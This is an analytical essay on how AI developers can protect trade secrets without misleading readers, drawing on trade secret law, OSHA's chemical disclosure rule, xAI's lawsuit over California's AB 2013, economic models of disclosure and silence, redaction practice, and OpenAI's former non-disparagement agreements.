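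It is fairly clear that trade secret law does not require companies to keep their own secrets. The European directive leaves in place any law that requires owners to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. The US statute, as reproduced in Seton Hall Law's teaching materials, makes exceptions for lawful government activity, and a further provision gives immunity to employees who report suspected crimes in confidence. But an owner that publishes a secret loses it for good, so the law still gives companies a strong incentive to stay silent.

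Organisations are most tempted to lie when refusing to answer would reveal the secret. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the need to keep such talks secret made them immaterial to investors, and noted that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. The case did not involve a trade secret, but its reasoning also supports the that view that an organisation protecting one may be justified in declining to answer but not in answering falsely.

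### When the hazard is hard to separate from the secret

The weakest of the four premises is that a hazard can be stated without revealing the secret method behind it. The premise holds for Lab A's original test, because "the model solved eleven of forty exercises" reveals almost nothing about the harness. For other facts, it is harder to separate the hazard from the method.

Failed experiments can be trade secrets. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state trade secret laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, since a competitor that knew this could avoid the same expense. Suppose Lab A spends months on a new way of training its model to refuse hacking requests, and the method fails. Lab A can report that the model still helps attackers without describing the method.

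The separation no longer holds if Lab A has told the public that it relies on a particular method and then discovers that the method does not work, because reporting the failure gives rivals the result of its research. That result may be a trade secret, but Lab A's earlier statement is now false and readers are still relying on it. At a minimum, Lab A has to withdraw the statement, even if rivals guess why. Secrecy also does the most damage in this case, since other developers may be relying on the same method.

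**The amount of training compute** is a single number, so Lab A cannot remove a secret recipe from it and publish the rest. A rival could combine the number with the model's test scores to estimate how efficiently Lab A trains. The number also matters for safety. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings additional duties. Lab A could keep the exact figure secret by publishing a range, or by stating only that the model is above the legal threshold. A range is honest if it is narrow enough for the reader's purpose and Lab A has not chosen it to suggest a smaller model than it built.

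xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a Californian law on disclosing training data in court. Its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that its data sources have commercial value as secrets, because rivals who learned them would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues for disclosure on safety grounds. CAIDP thinks removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it.

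Lab A could state that it removed papers on making pathogens more infectious without naming its sources. Checking that statement would require searching the data, however, so a reader without access would need a reviewer who has it. Being able to describe a hazard without naming sources helps even less when the complaint is about a source. For example, an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her drawings is asking for a fact that the developer may regard as secret.

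Suppose Lab A has an unreleased model that is far better at hacking than the one it sells. From the size of the gap, rivals could learn how fast Lab A is progressing and that a large improvement is possible, which may be worth knowing even without the method. The gap also creates a hazard, because someone could steal the unreleased model or staff could misuse it. Lab A could report the gap in broad terms, delay the report, or give the details in confidence to a reviewer or regulator. If it does none of these, it can still describe the released model truthfully, as long as it makes clear that the description covers only that model, but it cannot honestly write "our models stay below the threshold".

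In all four cases Lab A has an alternative to making a false statement, but sometimes it cannot fully describe the hazard in public without a commercial cost.

### The rule on hazardous chemicals

Workplace safety law has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. Workers need to know whether a solvent will burn them or damage their lungs, and its maker may want to hide what it contains. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, addresses this in paragraph (i) of its hazard communication rule, 29 CFR 1910.1200. The maker must supply a safety data sheet, a standard document that describes a chemical's dangers. It may leave a chemical's identity off the sheet only if it meets four conditions:

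- It can support the claim that the identity is a trade secret.
- The sheet still discloses the chemical's properties and effects.
- The sheet states that the maker is withholding the identity as a trade secret.
- The maker gives the identity to health professionals, employees and their representatives in the circumstances that the rule sets out.

*Hazard Communication System Citation Prevention* (EC&M, 2025), an article for electrical contractors, points out that merely asserting secrecy does not meet the condition that a trade secret claim be supported. It also notes that OSHA does not define "supported". A parallel rule for mines, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guidance, also requires the operator to identify the chemical in a way that lets people refer to it without revealing the secret.

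In a medical emergency, the maker must disclose the chemical's identity at once if the treating clinician needs it for treatment. According to OSHAcademy, a safety-training provider, the maker cannot wait for a written statement of need or a confidentiality agreement, though it may require both as soon as circumstances permit. Outside emergencies, health professionals and workers can request the identity in writing, and the maker may ask them to keep it confidential. If the maker refuses to disclose it, it must give written reasons and evidence for its trade secret claim, and the person who asked can refer the refusal to OSHA.

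The original 1983 rule protected secrecy more strongly. A federal appeals court upheld most of it in 1985 but objected to the definition of a trade secret, which covered identities that a competitor could readily discover by reverse engineering. The court also objected to the limits on access for workers and their representatives. OSHA (1985) then revised both parts.

### How far the chemical rule carries over to AI

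Much of the rule would transfer easily to Lab A's cyber test. Lab A could keep its harness secret and add a passage like this to its report:

> We withhold the design of our test harness, Harness H, as a trade secret. It lets the model keep notes between attempts and use several extra tools. The model solved six of the forty exercises without Harness H and eleven with it.

This statement names the withheld item, says that Lab A is withholding it and describes its effect, so a reader learns that the harness nearly doubled the score. To complete the parallel, Lab A would need to keep evidence that the harness is secret and valuable, and show the design to people with a good reason to see it.

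The comparison is weaker in other respects. Chemical makers can classify a substance by established categories, such as flammable or carcinogenic, and use standard tests for many of them. AI developers have no equally settled list of hazards, and their test results depend heavily on the method, as with Meta's cyber tests. A reader who knows that the model solved eleven exercises but not how Lab A tested it cannot judge whether it would have solved twenty with a better harness. A chemical's withheld identity usually matters less to the worker, who can act on the warning without it.

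An AI rule would also need to say who can obtain trade secrets in an emergency, as a clinician can under the chemical rule. The closest equivalent is probably a team responding to an attack in which someone used the model. That team might need to know how the attacker got round the model's refusals, or which tools the model could operate. But those details could help other attackers, so the developer would have to consider security as well as its commercial interest. The chemical rule requires disclosure in an emergency partly because a doctor can treat one patient without publishing the formula. An AI rule could likewise restrict what the response team may pass on.

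A requirement to support a claim of secrecy is effective only if someone can judge the evidence. OSHA can examine a chemical maker's evidence, but if no regulator or reviewer can examine Lab A's, readers of its report have little more than Lab A's word that the information is a trade secret.

### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

When a government forces a company to publish a trade secret, the company may argue that the government has taken its property. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

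The leading case is *Ruckelshaus*. Companies had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a pesticide. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could disclose much of this data and use it when considering applications from rivals. Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property under the Takings Clause, but that disclosure is a taking only if it defeats an expectation of secrecy that was reasonable when the company submitted the data. The outcome depended on the date:

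| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Whether disclosure could be a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Disclosure on known terms | No |

Even for data from the years when the government had promised confidentiality, Monsanto could seek payment but could not block disclosure. The ruling leaves governments considerable room to require safety information as a condition of selling a product, especially if they announce the terms first.

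### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists what the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers models released since the start of 2022.

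xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. In January it asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its cleaning methods. It described its security measures, including confidentiality terms for all staff and access limited by role and by time, and made three constitutional arguments:

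- Publication would take its property without compensation, because a trade secret is worthless once everyone can read it. xAI also argued that it had begun investing in early 2023, before any legislator introduced the bill, and that the law gives developers no way to mark information as confidential.
- The law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment, and does so for little benefit. Consumers care about how a model performs, xAI argued, so the main readers of a list of datasets would be competitors.
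- The law is too vague, since it does not define "dataset" and a developer cannot tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages.

All three arguments concern a right to withhold information. xAI did not claim a right to publish anything inaccurate.

California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The state described the required information as factual and commercial, and the law's wording as clear enough to follow. This reply gets some support from the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already posted general summaries without suing, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Sokhansanj argues that if the state accepts such summaries, xAI will find it harder to show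 that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement. According to PPC Land, he accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and so could sue, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments. He acknowledged that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had written about the industry in general terms and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely, and found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, though he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win the speech argument. On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

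The judge's objection on trade secrets resembles OSHA's condition that a manufacturer support its trade secret claim. A company can support such a claim without disclosing the secret, because courts can receive evidence in confidence. xAI's own motion cites court orders protecting AI training data in other lawsuits.

Each side can rely on part of *Ruckelshaus*. xAI compiled some of its data before anyone proposed AB 2013, and Sokhansanj thinks that applying the law to earlier models could strengthen a takings claim. But Monsanto succeeded only for the years in which a statute had expressly promised confidentiality, whereas xAI relies on trade secret law in general. On the other hand, Monsanto had submitted its data to a regulator in exchange for permission to sell, while xAI had kept its information inside the company. The argument from expectations is much weaker for models whose data xAI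 gathers now that the law is in force.

xAI also relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. The case shows that a public health purpose does not always save a disclosure law. A law that lets companies withhold the secret itself runs less risk of the same result. Sokhansanj gives the example of SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety that permits developers to redact trade secrets.

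xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports, called the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom". California defended it in July, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief that the institute filed, arguing that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited recent decisions of their own court upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement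 for now, so even a loss for xAI would leave it free to return to the trial court with specific evidence about its own datasets.

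## What readers may infer from silence and redaction

A company with a genuine trade secret may decline to publish it, so Lab A could decline to answer questions about its cyber tests. Readers would then have to decide what to infer from the silence. Economists studied this problem in the early 1980s, with sellers and buyers in place of developers and readers. They found that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer almost everything a silent seller withholds.

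### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors can mislead buyers by keeping quiet about quality. In his example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may print that number on the label, print a minimum such as "at least three", or leave the label off, but may not print anything false.

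Suppose the seller leaves the label off. A buyer can reason that a seller with three apples in the box would have printed "at least three" to get a higher price. The same reasoning applies to every number above zero, so the box must be empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven". Because buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by disclosing the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*. The sellers with the fullest boxes label them, which lowers what buyers expect of the unlabelled ones and gives the next-best sellers a reason to label theirs. This continues until only sellers with empty boxes have nothing to gain from a label.

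Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

A lower score on the hacking exercises is better news for Lab A. If readers knew that the threshold was twenty exercises out of forty, they should take "it stayed below our threshold" to mean that the model solved nineteen, because a developer with a score of eleven would have published that number. If Lab A published no result, readers should assume that the model solved all forty.

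Few people would go that far, and they would usually be right not to, because the argument needs all of these premises:

1. **The seller cannot lie.** Grossman assumes that buyers can check every statement after the sale at no cost, for example by opening the box and counting.
2. **Disclosure is free.** The seller loses nothing by printing the label.
3. **Buyers know that the seller has the facts.** Otherwise a missing label might only mean that nobody counted.
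4. **Buyers can tell when something is missing.** Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
5. **Everyone agrees on what counts as good news.** All buyers prefer more apples.
6. **Buyers draw the sceptical conclusion.** They need no past dealings with the seller, but they have to think through the seller's motives.

If all six premises held, a law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. Grossman developed the argument partly to test the case for disclosure laws. AI developers disclose much less than he would predict, as their low average on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests, so some of the premises must fail for them.

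The premise about good news may fail because readers can disagree about which results are good. A high score on a hacking test worries a regulator, but a customer who wants to use the model to find weaknesses in their own network may welcome it. A developer that says nothing about its model's hacking skills could be hiding a high score from the regulator or a low one from the customer, and a reader cannot tell which.

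Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that every omitted item is no better than the worst one reported. If Lab A ran twelve comparable tests and its summary has room for three, a sceptical reader should assume that the other nine went no better than the worst of the three. But the reader needs to know that there were twelve tests, a number Lab A could disclose without helping its rivals.

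### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling does not work for sales talk. In Grossman's example, a doctor says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Any ulcer doctor can say this, so patients learn nothing from whether a doctor says it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed messages that the receiver cannot check. A better-informed sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

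In a simple version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver tries to estimate it. The sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The receiver cannot trust an exact figure, because the sender would inflate it. The sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver estimates 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is midway between those two estimates, so either message suits it equally. Senders with lower numbers prefer "low", and those with higher numbers prefer "high". If the sender wanted the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, no message would be credible.

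A developer that always wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible has an even stronger motive to exaggerate. If readers had no other information, the statement "we believe the risk is very low" should not change their minds. In practice it carries some weight, but only because someone might eventually check it, and the developer could face legal action or lose its reputation if it were found to be false.

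Grossman also described how sellers who cannot prove quality can offer a guarantee against a later event that everyone can observe. A car maker that finds it hard to show a car is well built can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will doubt the quality of any car sold with less than a full warranty. Lab A could keep its harness secret and promise to compensate victims if someone uses its model in a serious cyberattack. This promise would be weaker than a car warranty, because victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used and the losses could exceed everything Lab A owns.

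### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Zhu's slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, explain that disclosure reduces the value of the firm's asset by a "proprietary cost". The manager therefore discloses only news that is better than some threshold. For Lab A, the cost might be what it loses when rivals learn about its harness.

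A simplified version shows how the threshold arises. Verrecchia's investors dislike risk, but readers here care only about averages. Suppose that the quality of a developer's model, meaning how safe it is, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its model's quality and can prove it at a cost of *c*. Readers value a model at its quality if the developer discloses it, and otherwise at the average quality of all the silent developers' models.

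- A developer of quality *q* that discloses ends up with *q* − *c*.
- If every developer below a threshold *t* stays silent, their average quality is *t*/2, so each of them gets *t*/2.
- A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure | Share of developers that stay silent | Value readers put on a silent developer |
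|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

If disclosure lowers a developer's payoff by 0.2, a developer of quality 0.35 stays silent, because it would get 0.15 by disclosing and gets 0.2 by staying silent. A developer of quality 0.05 also stays silent, and readers value it at 0.2, four times its true quality. Readers are right about the silent developers on average, but they cannot tell which are protecting a secret and which are using secrecy as an excuse. When disclosure does real harm, developers with bad news can therefore hide it more easily.

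Developers can also benefit from overstating how much disclosure would hurt them. Suppose readers believe that every developer would lose 0.2 by disclosing, but Lab A would lose nothing. If its quality is 0.15, it does better by staying silent and letting readers value it at 0.2. This incentive is a reason for the chemical rule's condition that a maker must be able to support its claim to a trade secret.

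Confidential review can lower the cost of disclosure, because a reviewer can examine the harness and publish only a conclusion. If the cost falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of developers who stay silent falls from 40% to 10%. The average cost per developer also falls, from 0.12 (60% of developers at 0.2 each) to 0.045 (90% at 0.05 each), even though more developers disclose. This assumes that readers trust the reviewer as much as they would trust their own check.

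The general pattern does not depend on these numbers. Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that the threshold for disclosure in Verrecchia's model rises with the cost of disclosing. Richarson also describes Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. A developer may therefore find it easier to keep quiet about a rough test than about a rigorous one.

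### When readers do not know whether the facts exist

Lab A might be silent about cyber skills because it never tested for them. Ronald Dye published a model of this problem in 1985. In it, investors are unsure whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

In the example with qualities from 0 to 1, suppose that disclosure is again free, but that only 75 of every 100 developers have tested their models and the other 25 cannot prove that they have not. The threshold for disclosure is then one third. The 25 developers that did not test are silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 25 tested, found a quality below one third and also stayed silent, and their average is one sixth. The average for all 50 silent developers is therefore one third, which is what a developer at the threshold would get by disclosing.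 Half of the silent developers are hiding a result, but readers cannot tell which ones.

If 96 of every 100 developers had tested, the threshold would fall to one sixth, and four out of five silent developers would be hiding a score. Readers can infer more from silence when testing is more common. Requiring every developer to run a cyber test would therefore help readers even if nobody had to publish the score. Requiring developers to state whether they ran one would have a similar effect, and the answer would be of little use to a rival.

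### Whether readers are sceptical enough

In the models with disclosure costs or untested developers, readers still draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple game where a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

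Readers of model reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out. The effect could be large. In the disclosure-cost example, suppose half the readers treat a silent developer as average and value it at 0.5, while the other half reason correctly. If a developer receives the average of the two valuations, the disclosure threshold becomes (4*c* + 1)/3.

| Cost of disclosure | Silent share if all readers are sceptical | Silent share if half of them are |
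|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | 33% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% |

If half of readers are too trusting, a confidential review that cuts the cost of disclosure to 0.05 would still leave 40% of developers silent, the same share as at a cost of 0.2 when all readers are fully sceptical. The share of trusting readers is invented, but the example suggests that lowering the cost of disclosure may not be enough and that someone also needs to point out what reports leave out. A standard list of expected items, such as STREAM, makes this easier because readers can compare a report with it.

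Requiring disclosure does not solve the problem if the developer controls how clear the disclosure is. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complex to make their reports. They chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited, because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them. Receivers may not have realised that senders were using complexity strategically, or may have overestimated their own ability to process the information. Lab A could likewise disclose a bad result truthfully in a dense annex and expect many readers to miss it. The effect may be weaker for model reports than in the laboratory, because specialists read them and can explain them to others.

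### Four ways to withhold

Lab A can withhold a fact in several ways, which differ in how much a reader can tell about the gap.

| What Lab A does | What a reader can tell | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: it publishes nothing on the subject | Little, unless readers know that Lab A has the facts | When something else Lab A has published needs the missing fact |
| Uniform refusal: it always replies "we neither confirm nor deny this" | That Lab A will not answer, whatever the truth is | When Lab A presents a selective refusal as a fixed policy |
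| Marked redaction: it removes a passage and shows where and why | Where the gap is and what kind of fact is missing | When the stated reason is false, or the remaining text still gives a false picture |
| Unmarked deletion: it removes a passage and closes the gap | Nothing | When the missing passage would change how a reader understands the rest |

### Why a refusal has to be uniform

Sometimes even the existence of a secret is sensitive, as with an unreleased model that is far better at hacking than the one on sale. Suppose a journalist asks Lab A every month whether it has such a model. For eleven months, Lab A truthfully answers no. In the twelfth month it does have one and replies that it can neither confirm nor deny this, so the journalist now knows that the model exists.

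Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that the model exists. If Lab A refuses to answer only when the model exists, a refusal raises that chance to 100%. If Lab A also refuses in half of the cases where the model does not exist, a refusal raises it to about 18% (10 cases out of every 55 refusals). The chance stays at 10% only if Lab A always refuses. To protect the secret, Lab A therefore has to refuse even when the true answer would be harmless.

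Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Meta-Honesty* calls a consistent policy of not answering "Glomarization", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used for a secret salvage operation. He thinks it works for a narrow and predictable question, such as whether a particular submarine carries nuclear weapons, because most listeners would accept the policy. It fails for ordinary questions, because someone who might one day need to hide what they did last night would have to refuse every question about their evenings, and there are too many possible secrets for anyone to protect them all this way. People who do not know about the policy may also take a refusal as an admission.

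Lab A can adopt a policy of never commenting on one narrow subject, such as the abilities of unreleased models, and announce it before it has anything to hide. A policy of never commenting on safety would make its model reports pointless.

Under a policy of uniform refusal, Lab A also cannot deny having a dangerous unreleased model when it has none, even though a truthful denial might reassure its customers. If rival developers deny having such models whenever they truthfully can, outsiders will begin to suspect those that refuse. This is another case of unravelling, and it makes the policy hard to keep up unless several developers adopt it together or readers have accepted it in advance.

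Declining to comment is a poor way to handle test results for released models. If a developer publishes a model's score when it is below the danger threshold and declines to comment otherwise, readers who notice the pattern can infer the bad result. Other readers learn nothing about the danger.

Yudkowsky proposes that people should answer honestly when asked in what circumstances they would lie or mislead. He is writing about individuals, and accepts that even very honest people may lie in extreme cases, such as to protect fugitives from the Nazis. A company protecting a trade secret has no comparable excuse for lying, but it could be similarly open by publishing a list of the kinds of facts it withholds. Readers could then tell whether a particular omission fits the list.

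### Marked and unmarked deletions

Readers can't draw inferences from a redaction unless they can see that something is missing, which is also one of the premises of unravelling. An unmarked deletion therefore gives them no reason to be sceptical. If Lab A marks the deletion, readers can ask what kind of fact it removed and decide how sceptical to be.

Suppose that Lab A's internal report on a new model contains these two sentences:

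> The model stayed below our threshold on the standard exercises but crossed it when we used our newest harness, which runs several copies of the model and merges their notes.

The design of the harness is a trade secret, and Lab A prepares a public version. It has at least three options:

| Public version | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "The model stayed below our threshold on the standard exercises." | A half-truth, because readers will conclude that the model is below the threshold |
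| "The model stayed below our threshold on the standard exercises. [One sentence removed: trade secret.]" | Still misleading, because the removed sentence also contains a result, which is not a secret |
| "The model stayed below our threshold on the standard exercises. With our newest harness [eleven words removed: trade secret], it crossed the threshold." | Honest, because it removes only the design and reports the danger |

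The version that removes the whole second sentence shows that marking a redaction is not enough. A very sceptical reader might suspect that the words "trade secret" hide a bad result, but most would assume that Lab A was protecting a method. The stated reason has to cover everything that Lab A removed. California's SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows.

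Not every unmarked deletion is dishonest. If Lab A removes an engineer's telephone number from an annex, no reader draws a false conclusion. A simple test is to imagine showing the removed passage to someone who has read the public version. If they would change their mind about something that version had led them to believe, the deletion has created a half-truth. Cutting "with its refusals switched on" from the description of a test would create a half-truth, even though the cut is only a few words long. If Lab A changed "we ran three tests" to "we ran two tests" to hide a deletion, the new sentence would be false.

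A general notice at the front of a report, such as "we have removed some sensitive details", shows readers that the report is incomplete but not which claims the removals affect. If Lab A cannot mark the exact place of a removal without giving away a secret, it can at least state which sections contain removals and confirm that none of them changes a conclusion.

A redaction mark can also reveal what it is meant to hide. If Lab A usually publishes the number of exercises solved but redacts it whenever the number is high, the mark reveals the bad result, just as a selective refusal does. To avoid this, Lab A has to redact the same item in every report, whatever the result. This is reasonable for the design of the harness, which readers can often do without if they know the harness's effect, but much harder to justify for the score, which they need to judge the danger.

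Even with a careful mark, only someone who has read the full text can confirm that the eleven missing words describe a harness.

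## Staff who are free to contradict their employer

Lab A's engineers have read the full text. They know whether the eleven missing words describe a harness and whether the model failed a second test. If they are free to contradict Lab A in public and none of them does, readers have some reason to believe its statement.

### The argument from uncontradicted statements

Staff silence makes a company's statement more credible if four premises hold:

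1. Enough staff know the facts.
2. Some of them would speak up if the statement were false or misleading.
3. They are allowed to speak.
4. Outsiders can see that they are allowed to.

Security measures can leave too few staff who know the facts. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, to protect material such as its training techniques. Measures like these protect trade secrets and make a model harder to steal, but they leave fewer people able to recognise a false statement. Even an engineer who knows that one test went badly may assume that another team's later test explains the wording of the public report.

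Staff who know the facts may still prefer to keep quiet. Some are loyal to their colleagues, or believe that their company is more careful than its rivals and that harming it would make matters worse. Many also own shares, and an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her objection cut the company's value by a tenth.

Other staff fear for their jobs. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose large future payouts. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who report wrongdoing or danger, found similar worries in an anonymous survey. One respondent quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no figures for how many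 insiders share these worries.

A contract can take away staff's freedom to speak. If the contract is secret, outsiders cannot tell that staff have lost that freedom and may mistake their silence for agreement.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that Lab A's statement about its cyber test is false. Ten insiders know the facts. If the statement is false, each insider independently has a 10% chance of saying so publicly. Nobody would contradict a true statement.

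If each of ten employees independently has a 90% chance of staying silent about a false sentence, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If 300 out of 1,000 sentences are false, about 105 of those would go uncontradicted, along with all 700 true ones. The chance that an uncontradicted sentence is false is therefore 105 in 805, or about 13%.

If Lab A has gagged its staff, and each would speak with a probability of only 1%, about 271 of the 300 false sentences would go uncontradicted. The chance that an uncontradicted sentence is false would then be about 28%, so the reader would learn almost nothing from the staff's silence.

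The ten insiders are unlikely to decide independently, because they have the same managers, own the same shares and hear the same rumours about what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone at Lab A is too frightened to speak. If they are not, each has a 20% chance of speaking, so each insider's overall chance is still 10%. The table shows this case and some others, all starting from the same 30%.

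| Situation | Chance that nobody contradicts a false statement | Chance that the statement is false, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders, each 10% likely to speak | 35% | 13% |
| Ten insiders, each 1% likely to speak because of a gag | 90% | 28% |
| The reader thinks a gag is as likely as not | 63% | 21% |
| Only two insiders know the facts, each 10% likely to speak | 81% | 26% |
| Ten insiders who may all be frightened | 55% | 19% |
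| A hundred insiders who may all be frightened | 50% | 18% |
| Ten insiders who all speak or all stay silent, with a 10% chance of speaking | 90% | 28% |

If employees share the same fear of speaking out, Lab A gains little credibility by telling ten times as many of them. It would gain more by removing the cause of the fear, such as a threat to employees' shares. It also loses credibility if readers suspect a gag, even when there is none, so an honest company has a reason to publish the terms of its contracts with staff. Publishing them has little downside, and under the unravelling argument readers should wonder why a company doesn't.

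The example also assumes that staff never contradict a true statement, but some might do so because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. If each of the ten independent insiders had a 1% chance of objecting to a true statement, the chance that the company's statement was false would be 14% if all of them stayed silent and about 74% if at least one objected. An objection would then be a strong reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the company lied.

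### Protecting secrets and forbidding criticism

Companies need to bind their staff to secrecy to keep legal protection for their trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism, has a different purpose. The table shows how three kinds of agreement might apply to a former Lab A engineer, depending on their exact wording.

| What the engineer says in public | Agreement limited to trade secrets | Broad confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement agreement |
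|---|---|---|---|
| "The harness merges notes from several copies of the model." | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| "The report leaves out a test that the model failed." | Usually allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "Judging by its own report, Lab A tested too little." | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

Readers most need the sentence about the missing test, and it reveals nothing about how the harness works. A broad confidentiality agreement still blocks it, because the engineer learned about the test at work. Dropping non-disparagement agreements is therefore not enough to make staff free to contradict their employer. Lab A could add a term such as "You may say publicly that a company statement is false or misleading, provided that you do not describe a trade secret." This would not cover every case, since sometimes the existence of a test or a model is itself sensitive.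 An engineer in that position would need someone to tell in confidence.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that from at least 2017 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. It threatened to take back or freeze shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign. The agreement also required them to keep its terms secret. Outsiders could easily take the resulting silence to mean that former staff had no serious criticisms.

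The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. That figure came from an incomplete list of former staff, some of whom replied that they had never signed. The list included people who had moved to government institutes and other bodies that evaluate AI systems, where the public might expect them to speak frankly about OpenAI.

It is uncertain how much criticism the agreement suppressed. One signatory said that, as far as they could recall, financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. In their experience, criticism of AI companies was silenced more by confidentiality agreements and by informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. This is one person's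 account, and someone without a lawyer might have read the agreement more strictly.

After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI emailed former staff to release them from the ban on criticising the company. A person who had worked there in 2017 noticed that the email did not lift the duty to keep the agreement secret. They did not feel free to say that OpenAI had released them until they had asked for permission, so outsiders could not tell that they were allowed to criticise the company.

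The LessWrong post proposed a remedy based on the *warrant canary*, a notice on a company's website saying it has never received a secret order for its customers' data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that the company has received such an order. Under the proposal, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

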